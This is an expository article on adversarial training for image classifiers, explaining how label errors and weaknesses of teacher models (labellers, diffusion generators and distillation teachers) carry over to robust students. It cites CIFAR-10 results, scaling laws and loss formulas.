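# How Weaknesses in Teacher Models Pass into Synthetic Data for Adversarial Training

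## How teacher models supply data to adversarial training

In adversarial training, a machine-learning model trains on inputs that someone has altered to mislead it, paired with the correct answers, so that it learns to resist such inputs. This requires a lot of data, much of which now comes from other models. A model that generates, labels or judges the data is called a teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Many teachers are themselves easy to mislead, so a student might pick up the weakness that its training is meant to remove.

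Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used an ordinary classifier to label a million images from a diffusion model (a generator that makes pictures by removing noise step by step). They then adversarially trained a second classifier on those images and the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The labelling classifier was right on 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs but had no protection against attack. Such classifiers typically fail when attacked. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to attacks on images, a network with standard training scores 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% once an attacker may change each pixel slightly.

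The student classified 60.73% of the test images correctly under attack, compared with 54.44% for the same network adversarially trained without the generated images. Some of the student's labels must have been wrong, about 43,000 of the million if the teacher's error rate on test photographs carried over to the generated images. But the teacher's near-total failure under attack had no visible effect on the student, because of how adversarial training works.

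### Attacks and the training objective

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designs to make a system produce errors. For images, it gives a narrower definition, in which an input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an ordinary input $x$ and the model misclassifies it. The most common distance, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, limits how much any single pixel may change. Gowal and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The definition assumes that changes this small don't alter what the picture shows, so the right answer for $x$ is also right for $x'$.

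A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker with "white-box" access knows everything about the model, including its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes attacks on language models in terms of the attacker's knowledge, the constraints on the input and the computing effort. The constraints are harder to specify for text than for images, because text has no pixel values to bound.

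Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack. It is meaningful only for a specified threat model, and it tends to overestimate robustness. Finding the worst possible perturbation exactly is usually intractable, so testers run the strongest attacks they have, and a better attack can only lower the score. Random testing can't replace these attacks because it is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. For the same reason, high accuracy on ordinary inputs is little evidence that a teacher is robust. A fragile teacher does well on those inputs but fails on inputs chosen to mislead it.

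Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,M(w;\,x,\,y)\,\big], \qquad M(w;\,x,\,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(w;\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ for its label, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes the threat model allows, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $M$ is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that causes the largest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

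In practice the two alternate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from the image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the allowed set, and repeats. An ordinary training update then adjusts the weights using the altered image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 each within a budget of 8/255.

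The label $y$ stays fixed while the image changes. In the opening case, the teacher labeled the unaltered image, and the training procedure applied that label to every version of the image the attack could produce. The requirement that small changes not affect the label came from the training objective, so the teacher did not have to supply it, and it never labeled an attacked image.

### Four jobs for a teacher

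A teacher can produce the inputs. Huang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 1, 20 and 50 million images from a diffusion model, and the top entry on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy, used 300 million. Nobody attacks the generator here, so its damaging errors are failing to make some kinds of picture and making pictures unlike real ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) distinguishes unconditional generation, where a classifier labels each image afterwards, from conditional generation, where the generator starts from a class. If a conditional generator makes an image that doesn't match its class, the label is wrong. Synthetic inputs may also make models less robust under ordinary training. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports that models trained on synthetic images were significantly more vulnerable to adversarial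 examples than models trained on real ones, although the training objective and the amount of data also made a difference.

A teacher can also label ordinary inputs, as in the opening case and in robust self-training, the method of *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The teacher's accuracy on unaltered images is what matters here, and training seems to tolerate a wide range of error. When Gowal and colleagues substituted a labelling classifier that was right only 74.47% of the time, the student still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), different labelling classifiers disagreed on up to 10% of the synthetic images, but their students' performance differed only slightly.

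In adversarial distillation, the student is shown an altered image and learns to match a soft label, which is the teacher's full set of class probabilities. Some methods take the soft label from the unaltered image, so the teacher only has to label ordinary inputs, which is easier. Others show the teacher the same altered image $x+\delta$, and any wrong answer it gives becomes part of the training target. The teacher may still label the altered image correctly, because the attack targets the student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore measures how uncertain teachers are on adversarial examples made against the student. Even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness, according to *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025).

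With language models, a teacher may write the misleading prompts and the desired replies, or act as a judge model that decides whether a reply is acceptable. A teacher that writes the data does damage by omitting some kinds of attack and by presenting bad replies as good ones. If a judge model accepts a harmful reply, the student then trains on that verdict.

### What "error propagation" can mean

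People use the phrase for at least three different things, and a pipeline can suffer from any of them without the others.

The most obvious weakness a teacher can pass on is wrong labels, which can be detected by comparing its labels with human ones. A teacher that is vulnerable to adversarial examples will add few extra wrong labels if it sees only ordinary samples. Gowal and colleagues assume in their theory that the labelling classifier is correct on realistic images and that the generator doesn't produce images that happen to be adversarial to it. They argue that random sampling rarely produces such an image, because even strong attacks without access to a model's internals need thousands of queries to find one.

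A teacher can also label every example correctly and still leave gaps in what the data cover. Gowal and colleagues tested this by treating one generator's output as real data. They made the generated training set from 99% blurry random images and 1% realistic images, and varied the number of classes in the realistic images from zero to ten. Robust accuracy rose as more classes appeared, and large networks gained much more than small ones, so the damage from poor coverage depends on the student as well as the teacher. With all ten classes present, the largest network led the smallest by 17.37 percentage points.

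A student may also have shared failures, meaning that the same attacks fool both it and its teacher. Low robust accuracy in the student does not establish this, because the student may have weaknesses of its own. The direct test is to build attacks against the teacher, run them on the student, and compare the result with that of a student that had a different teacher or none. Attacks transferred from another model are usually weaker than attacks built for the target. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against a white-box attacker. A student with decent white-box robust accuracy, like the one in the opening case, has therefore probably avoided most of its teacher's failures within that threat model, even if nobody ran the direct test.

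The teachers discussed so far have weaknesses that arose by themselves in ordinary training. A poisoned teacher is a different problem because someone has tampered with its training data or weights, often to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists data poisoning separately from evasion, which means misleading a finished model through its inputs. Carlini and colleagues put backdoors outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, distinguishes backdoors from inference-time attacks by timing and access. An inference-time attacker needs access to the deployed system, while a backdoor is planted earlier and stays inactive until its trigger appears. The survey also warns against comparing success rates across the two kinds of attack.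 An experiment in which a backdoor passes from teacher to student shows that a deliberately designed behaviour can pass between models, but it is weak evidence that accidental weaknesses do too.

### Why ordinary data reveal so little about a teacher

Gaps in coverage explain how a student can fail even when its teacher makes no mistakes. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*, Ma and Ying (2020) distinguish the data generator, which determines which inputs appear, from the teacher, which labels them. Most accounts of learning combine the two. The teacher can label many inputs that the generator never produces. Ma and Ying count an input as adversarial when the teacher classifies it with confidence and the student disagrees.

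The simplest example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. The teacher ignores $x_2$. It labels a point A when $x_1$ is at least 0.5, B when $x_1$ is at most −0.5, and "uncertain" in between. The training data come only from two opposite corners of the square, where both features are at least 0.5 or both are at most −0.5. A student that draws the boundary as far as possible from both groups learns a boundary near the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. The teacher labels the point (0.6, −0.9) A, but the student labels it B because the features sum to −0.3. Every training label was correct, and the student is robust in the usual sense, since the nearest training points lie about 0.7 from its boundary. It can still misclassify points where the two features have opposite signs.

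Ma and Ying trained a network on 500 pictures of textured squares and 500 of untextured disks. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on new pictures like these. When they swapped the textures, accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the network had learned to classify by texture when a human teacher meant it to use shape. Filtering out the texture beforehand raised accuracy on the swapped pictures almost to the ordinary level.

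Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, give a version of the argument for neural networks. If the training inputs all lie in a flat slice of the input space, a teacher's first-layer weights can change in any direction at right angles to that slice without changing its labels on the training data. Many different teachers therefore fit the same data. The student matches its teacher inside the slice but can differ from it greatly outside. They conjecture that adversarial examples come from this mismatch outside the slice.

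Ma and Ying argue that a passive teacher, which only answers questions, may not be enough, and that an active one should explain how it classifies. Their proof uses parity functions. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the teacher labels it by whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions, always including the first, is odd or even. The training data contain only two strings, one all zeros and the other a 1 followed by zeros. Every teacher in the family labels these two strings identically, so the student cannot tell from the data which teacher it has. The student may propose features and learn, with a small error, how strongly each correlates with the teacher's labels on random strings. But it cannot learn every teacher in the family this way if the number of questions grows only polynomially with $d$. If the student knows that the teacher is a parity function and can request labels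 for strings it chooses, it can identify the teacher from $d+1$ labels, one for the all-zeros string and one for each string with a single 1.

The title is stronger than this comparison supports. The impossibility result already covers students designed for parity functions, so knowing the teacher's type is not enough by itself. In the easy case, the student also asks for exact labels at chosen points instead of noisy correlations. Much of the improvement comes from having the right inputs labeled, even though the teacher only answers queries.

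Ma and Ying define robustness relative to the teacher, which can be a neural network that counts as confident above 99% probability. A student that was perfectly robust by this definition would copy every confident mistake its teacher makes. Labels on ordinary inputs do not force the student to do this, because they leave the teacher's behaviour on other inputs unspecified, including its errors. Labels on attacked inputs do specify that behaviour, but they are useful only if the teacher classifies those inputs correctly.

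## Wrong labels on unlabelled and generated images

A teacher that labels only ordinary images can still harm its student by mislabelling some of them. This is simplest to study in robust self-training, which two groups developed in 2019 to make use of unlabelled photographs. First, a classifier trains in the ordinary way on human-labelled images. It then gives each unlabelled image a pseudo-label, the class it rates most probable. Finally, a new network trains adversarially on both sets of images.

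In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of small web pictures from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of these pictures show nothing in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a selection network with an eleventh class for "none of these" and kept the 50,000 images per CIFAR-10 class on which it was most confident, 500,000 in all. The selection was rough, and many of the images chosen as frogs or deer showed neither animal. The classifier that then labelled the images was right on 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

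The student reached 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, the best earlier method without extra data. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Part of the gain came from avoiding robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images alone produced this overfitting, and adding the other 500,000 images eliminated it.

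As a control, they also trained a student on the same images and pseudo-labels using ordinary training. It scored 96.4% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so the robustness came from the adversarial training and not from the pseudo-labels.

A second dataset, SVHN, made it possible to measure directly how much the teacher's mistakes reduced robust accuracy. It has about 73,000 core training photographs of house numbers and 531,000 easier extra ones, all with human labels. Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels on the extra images with a classifier's predictions. The extra images helped almost as much with these pseudo-labels as with the true labels. Robust accuracy, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels.

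### Why a fragile labeller can produce a robust student

Both 2019 groups analysed the method in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is $x = y\mu + \text{noise}$, where $\mu$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and it learns $\theta$ by averaging $y_i x_i$ over its training examples. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ can shift $\theta^\top x$ by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so

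$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta - \epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

With ten labelled examples in 1.6 million dimensions, $\sigma \approx 63$, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and entries of $\mu$ about 1 in size, averaging gives each weight a signal of about 1 and noise of about 20. The signals add up across dimensions while the noise partly cancels, so the classifier is right about 84% of the time. But an attacker can exploit all 1.6 million noisy weights at once, which reduces robust accuracy to only about 1% and makes the classifier a fragile teacher in the sense used here.

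The teacher then labels 1,000 new inputs, about 160 of them wrongly, and a student is trained on them by averaging again. The correct labels add $\mu$ to the sum and the wrong ones subtract it, which leaves a signal of $0.84 - 0.16 = 0.68$ in each weight. The noise falls to about 2 because there are a hundred times as many examples. The student's robust accuracy is above 99%. The teacher's mistakes weakened the signal but hardly changed its direction, since the noise in the ten original examples is unrelated to the noise in the new ones.

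Carmon and colleagues proved more generally that if $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for ordinary accuracy, then $n_0$ labels and about $288\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 0.1%. The number of examples needed to learn from human labels alone grows at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, but every example must be labelled. If only half the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the student needs four times as many in total. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that a single labelled example can be enough when the noise is small.

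The model explains why label errors need not ruin a student, but it leaves out real networks' need for adversarial training. In the model, the student learns by the same averaging as its teacher, and more data alone makes it robust. On CIFAR-10, more data with ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy. The model's label errors are also less harmful than real ones because they average out over many examples. If a teacher labels every hairless cat a dog, more images of hairless cats won't correct the error.

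### What one wrong label costs

If a teacher labels 1,000,000 images and is right 95% of the time, the student receives 50,000 wrong labels, as many as there are images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

In ordinary training, the network is trained to give the wrong answer for a mislabelled image at one point, but in adversarial training it is trained to give that answer for every altered version the attacker may make. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker can make small changes to any of the 3,072 numbers. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the attack may well make the cat easier to recognise, and the network still has to learn "dog".

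TRADES gets to the same place by a slightly different route. Carmon and colleagues used this form of its loss:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta\,\max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here $p$ gives the network's class probabilities, $x'$ ranges over the permitted versions of $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The label appears only in the first term, which uses the unaltered image. The second term penalises any change in prediction between that image and its permitted versions, so when the network has learned a wrong label, this term trains it to make the same wrong prediction on those versions too.

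Contrary to this reasoning, Uesato and colleagues found that wrong labels harmed adversarial training less than ordinary training. They trained labelling classifiers on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and students on another 20,000, of which 4,000 kept their true labels and 16,000 received pseudo-labels. In one series, they replaced labels with random wrong classes. Robust accuracy barely moved as the error rate rose from 1% to 20%, and it fell by less than 10 points even with half the labels wrong. In the other series, the errors came from real classifiers, weakened by training on as few as 500 images. Robust accuracy was roughly flat between 7% and 23% error. In the same series, students with ordinary training lost about 0.78 points of ordinary accuracy for every point of labelling error.

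To explain this, they split the robust error into the error on unaltered images and the share of images on which an attack can change the network's answer, whatever that answer was. The network of Mądry and colleagues was right on 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 46% of attacked ones, so the first part is 13 points of its 54% robust error and the second accounts for the remaining 41. Training on a wrongly labelled image increases the first part, but it still teaches the network to give the same answer when a realistic image is slightly altered, which reduces the larger second part.

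Fairly accurate labels still contribute a good deal, but the last few per cent of label accuracy contributes little. Uesato and colleagues tested a version in which the student has to match only its own current answer on the unaltered image. With 4,000 human labels and 32,000 unlabelled images, it gained 12.9 points over training on the labelled images alone. Their best version, which added fixed pseudo-labels, raised the result from 32.5% to 54.1%, while true labels for all the images gave 55.5%. Carmon and colleagues found a similar gap with their 500,000 images, where a version without fixed pseudo-labels reached 56.5% and the standard version 62.5%.

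Random label errors did less harm than a real classifier's errors. With about half the labels wrong, students trained with random errors stayed 8.0 points ahead of the best method that used no unlabelled data, while those trained with a real classifier's errors stayed 6.3 points ahead. The difference is modest, but in the direction one would expect from mistakes that cluster. Similar pictures with correct labels can outweigh a teacher's isolated mistakes, but there are few of these when the teacher gets a whole kind of picture wrong.

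These tests used only 16,000 pseudo-labelled images, but Gowal and colleagues' earlier-described result with a weaker labeller suggests the same at a larger scale. If that labeller's accuracy carried over to the generated images, it mislabelled about 212,000 more of the million images than the better labeller did, yet the student lost only 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

Some unlabelled images belong to none of the dataset's classes, so any label they get is wrong. Uesato and colleagues also collected images from 80 Million Tiny Images, chosen by search keyword and classifier confidence. Adding 200,000 of these raised robust accuracy from 52.58% to 53.35%, on a network the same size as the TRADES network they compared it with. Adding 500,000 lowered it to 48.99%, which they attribute to images outside the ten classes. (Their headline result of 56.30% used the 200,000 images and a much deeper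 network.) Carmon and colleagues improved robust accuracy with 500,000 images. Their "none of these" class may have kept out more of the irrelevant images, but the two groups also used different networks and attacks, so we can't tell from this comparison.

### From collected images to generated ones

With a generator, researchers don't need to search the web for suitable pictures. Gowal and colleagues used a million generated images in 2021, and later work mainly increased the scale. Most recent work, including that of Huang and colleagues, follows a training recipe that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. According to figures that Huang and colleagues collected, the recipe gave 63.35% robust accuracy with 1 million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million on the same network, though the second run also trained for six times as many passes. A larger network with 50 million images reached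 70.69%. All three figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench also uses.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They made seven kinds of synthetic dataset, some of them deliberately poor, by cutting a diffusion model's denoising to as few as five steps. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million images. To measure image quality they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which runs real and generated images through a fixed recognition network and compares the statistics of the resulting features:

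$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets match on these statistics. Scores for the seven datasets ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

One of the scaling laws they fitted predicts the adversarial loss of a network with $N$ weights after training on $D$ images:

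$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The other letters are fitted constants, and $\epsilon$ here does not refer to the size of an attack. The first term shrinks with a larger network and the second with more images. The last term remains however large both become, and it is bigger when FID is worse, so poor images limit the student even if more of them are added. The law predicted the losses on two datasets that were not used to fit it. It fitted badly when they included the worst dataset, so they built another formula for that case.

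According to these laws, earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they trained on. With a better balance, a network with 79 million weights scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for one with 267 million weights, and used no more training compute. The largest network from the same work, at 73.71%, is the RobustBench leader mentioned earlier. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so the human-labelled photographs were not essential once they had been used to build the generator.

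With perfect images and unlimited computing, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. This is a long extrapolation, since the study's best network used a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and matching human performance would take an estimated total of about $10^{30}$.

Outside adversarial training, the type of data also seems to matter more than the amount. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models against distortions such as masks and changes of artistic style. The most robust model, trained on a carefully selected collection, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as much data. The models also differed in size and design, so this result is only suggestive.

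Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. They cite earlier work finding that diffusion-model images are easier to classify than real ones. They also found that a student trained on generated images needs fewer independent directions in its internal features to keep 99% of its accuracy (11 compared with 14).

Their own method uses the generator as a teacher in a different way. While the student processes an attacked image, an extra training term pulls its internal features towards those a diffusion model computes from the unattacked image with a little random noise added. This raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42% with changes of up to 4/255. The diffusion model improves the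 student's robustness even though its own features are only mildly robust. A classifier that reads those features directly withstands small changes better than an ordinary network does, but falls well short of an adversarially trained one.

A feature teacher can lower robust accuracy. When Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model as the teacher with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with 1 million generated images was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without a feature teacher.

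### Label errors that FID misses

FID is calculated without labels, so shuffling the class names in a set of generated images would not change the score. This doesn't matter for an unconditional generator, since a separate classifier labels its images. But when a conditional generator makes the common mistake of producing an image that doesn't match its label, FID, the usual quality score, cannot detect it.

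To measure how large the effect can be, Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained conditional diffusion models on CIFAR-10 after replacing some labels with random wrong ones. They increased the amount of training so that every model saw the same number of correct labels. A separate classifier checked whether each generated image matched its intended class. They also trained ordinary classifiers on data with the same error rates.

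| Wrong labels in training | Generated images that match their class | Accuracy of a classifier trained on such labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| 9% | 84.2% | 95.1% |
| 23% | 69.9% | 90.2% |
| 33% | 57.9% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 85.4% |

FID stayed relatively stable throughout. The pictures still looked like CIFAR-10 pictures, but more and more of them showed the wrong thing.

Peng and Jin call this catastrophic and attribute it to how little information a class label gives the generator. A simpler explanation for much of it is that generators learn to reproduce the range of pictures they saw under each label, including the mislabelled ones. A classifier only has to pick the most likely class, so it can be right even when many of its training labels were wrong, as long as the correct class is still the most common. If half the pictures labelled "cat" show something else, a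 generator that copied its data faithfully would make a matching picture about 47% of the time, given the 94.1% starting point. The measured figure was 40.6%, so the generator added some errors, but most came from the training data.

On these figures, anyone whose labels are already unreliable would be safer generating images first and having a classifier label them than asking a conditional generator for a class. Wrong labels also limit what the scaling laws can predict, because Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives the same loss for two datasets with the same FID, even if one has ten times as many wrong labels. The later discussion of safeguards covers general methods for checking and filtering such data.

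### When the attack changes the right answer

Some wrong labels don't come from a teacher. They arise because a permitted change sometimes does alter what a picture shows.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to name the object in each attacked image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the labelled class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of another class. In the rest, the labelled object was no longer visible.

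Average human accuracy is 90.46%, assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly. This is very close to the predicted ceiling for networks, which the researchers take as support for their scaling laws. But three colleagues are a small sample, and the invalid images came from attacks on one particular network. Removing these images raises that network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

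Labels can also become wrong during training, and Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that they do. When an attack makes a cat look like a dog, the training procedure still labels the image "cat", so the label is wrong even if the original dataset was labelled perfectly. This probably becomes more common as the student improves, because changes that mean nothing to a person can fool a fragile network, whereas an attack on a robust one may have to change what the picture seems to show. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite supports this, since attacks made against robust networks fooled people more easily. A more accurate teacher can't prevent these errors if it labels only the original image. Having the teacher label the attacked image too might prevent them, but would introduce new mistakes.

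### Similarity to the test images

Researchers also disagree about whether the gains from generated images are as large as they look. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the features of synthetic training images with those of the test images. The synthetic sets were significantly more similar to the test images than the original training photographs were, and the gains were largest on the test images with the closest matches. Training on the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set could give about as much robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that the leading models have in effect been trained on near-copies of the test images, and that current scores may overstate the models' robustness on new images.

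Carmon and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem in 2019. Before choosing any images, they removed every web picture whose pixels were close to those of a test photograph, which cut the candidates from about 79 million to 66 million. This filter would miss a picture with similar features but different pixels.

The similarity doesn't prove that anything improper happened. Wang and colleagues' recipe uses no real images beyond the original training set to build its generator, so the generator never had the test photographs to copy. Pan and colleagues attribute the close matches to the number of images. A good generator that makes hundreds of millions of small pictures will produce some that resemble almost any photograph of the same kind, including photographs nobody has taken yet. If that explains the matches, the advantage would carry over to new pictures from the same source,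 and the scores would be fair for those. The 1% experiment can't show whether this explanation is right, because it used the test images to decide which synthetic images to keep. A fresh set of test photographs, collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, would be a better check. If robust accuracy fell much further on it for models trained on synthetic images than for models trained without them, the objection would be right.

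If a small fraction of the images provides most of the benefit, a dataset's overall error rate is also a poor guide to the harm its wrong labels cause. In a set of a million images, the most useful 1% is 10,000 images. A teacher with 95% overall accuracy would mislabel 50,000 images, which could include all 10,000 of the most useful ones.

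## Wrong teacher labels on attacked inputs

Robust self-training keeps only the teacher's most probable class, while adversarial distillation keeps all the class probabilities. Some versions of distillation take these probabilities from attacked images, where a fragile teacher is most likely to be wrong.

The method builds on knowledge distillation, in which a student network, often a small one, learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. For each batch of training images, an attack such as PGD searches for small changes that make the current student fail. The teacher, whose weights usually stay fixed, then computes class probabilities for either the original images or the attacked ones. A training update moves the student's probabilities on the attacked images closer to the teacher's. The next batch needs new attacks because the student has changed.

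### Where each method consults the teacher

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, first trained students only on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary teacher correctly classified 94.75% of unaltered images but 0.0% of attacked ones, and its students also scored 0.0% under attack. An adversarially trained teacher with 44.46% robust accuracy produced a student with 38.21%. But a larger robust teacher, with 45.75%, produced a student with only 5.46%, so a robust teacher was not enough by itself.

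They therefore added the attack and called the result Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD). Its loss is

$$L_{\text{ARD}} = \alpha t^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S^t(x'),\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S^t(x),\,y\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(S^t(z),\,y\big)$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's class probabilities, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ again measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. The temperature $t$ divides the networks' raw scores before they become probabilities, so a higher $t$ makes the probabilities more even. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the human label $y$. Goldblum and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 1, which removes $y$ from the training update but not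 from the attack.

ARD gives the student the attacked image $x'$ but gives the teacher only the original $x$. The student that had reached 38.21% rose to 50.22% with ARD, nearly six points above its teacher. The teacher fails on more than half of the images when an attacker targets it, but those failures never enter the labels ARD uses.

Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), from Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removes the human label altogether:

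$$L_{\text{RSLAD}} = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big) + \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert\le\epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(z),\,T(x)\big)$$

The teacher still sees only $x$, but its soft label now guides the attack as well as the training. With equal training time, ARD gave a student 49.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Switching only the attack to RSLAD's version raised this to 50.35%, switching only the training loss raised it to 49.94%, and switching both raised it to 51.49%. RSLAD also depends more heavily on the teacher. If the teacher mistakes a cat for a dog, the attack changes the image to make the student's answer less like "dog", and no human label corrects the mistake.

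A third method, AdaAD, does use the teacher's outputs on attacked images. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) describes AdaAD's attack as a search for the altered image on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, after which the student is trained to match the teacher's output for that image.

| Method | The attack moves the student's answer away from | Target for the attacked image |
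|---|---|---|
| ARD | the human label | teacher's probabilities for the original |
| RSLAD | teacher's probabilities for the original | teacher's probabilities for the original |
| AdaAD | teacher's probabilities for the attacked image | teacher's probabilities for the attacked image |

With AdaAD, a teacher's mistakes on attacked images can enter the training targets directly, whereas in ARD and RSLAD only its outputs for unaltered images can do harm.

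### Soft labels from an ordinary teacher

An ordinary teacher can do harm even when it is given only unaltered images. To test this, Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train the same student on each of three kinds of soft label, which came from a robust teacher, an ordinary teacher, and label smoothing. Label smoothing is a fixed rule that takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it over the others.

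| Source of soft labels | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the best checkpoint is the saved version of the student that did best against a PGD attack. The ordinary teacher's labels gave a worse result than label smoothing, which ignores the image. Label smoothing also led to robust overfitting. Its student lost about four points of robust accuracy between the best checkpoint and the end of training, while the robust teacher's student lost only 0.17 points.

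Wrong labels are unlikely to explain why the ordinary teacher had the worse student, since the robust teacher was less accurate on unaltered test images. It was right on 84.92% of them, while ordinary networks in the same study were right on 93% to 95%.

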